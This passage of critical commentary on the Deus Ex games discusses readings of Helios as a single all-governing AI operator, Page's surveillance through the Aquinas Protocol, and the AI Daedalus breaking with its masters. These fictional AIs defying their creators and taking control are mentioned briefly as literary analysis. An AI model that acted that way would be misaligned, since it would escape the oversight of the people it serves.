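Bitcoin is a digital currency whose record of payments is kept on many computers. Each can check the others' copies, so users don't have to trust a single operator. Helios would be the single operator of everything, so somebody who admires Bitcoin for not requiring that trust should probably prefer a government with several independent powers, which JC defends in his first debate with Helios.

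### Warnings about concentrated power

The game gives better support to writers who cite it as a warning about concentrated power. Dodds writes that all the games are concerned with how AI and digital technology could let elites centralise power by monitoring and manipulating global communications. In the original, Page does this with the Aquinas Protocol. Dodds also asks whether an intelligent machine could have its own morality or would always be a tool of its masters. The example of Daedalus suggests that a machine could break with its masters, but readers worried about Page would be unwise to count on that.

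*Modern Artifacts*, an undergraduate thesis from DePaul University, interprets the 2000 game as a contribution to contemporary debates about globalisation and the growing power of economic institutions over political ones. This fits the Hong Kong bartender's complaint that the West has no government, only financial power, and the role of Page, a businessman whose conspiracy directs public agencies. In this reading, the AIs matter because they make existing private power more effective.

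The sequel has received similar treatment. PC Gamer's *Deus Ex's maligned sequel was the most 2026 game of 2003* (2026), a half-joking column, compares the Collapse with the financial crisis of 2008. The column focuses on the new rulers who followed, especially Chad Dumier, who cares more about stable prices than about housing people or curing disease. It reads him as an example of a present-day politics that manages decline but never reverses it.

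The parallel between the two crises is weak, since a worldwide blackout caused one and the columnist blames the other on the greed of bankers and others. The portrait of Dumier is more persuasive, but it doesn't depend on AI, because he and Nicolette DuClare rule through trade and religion.
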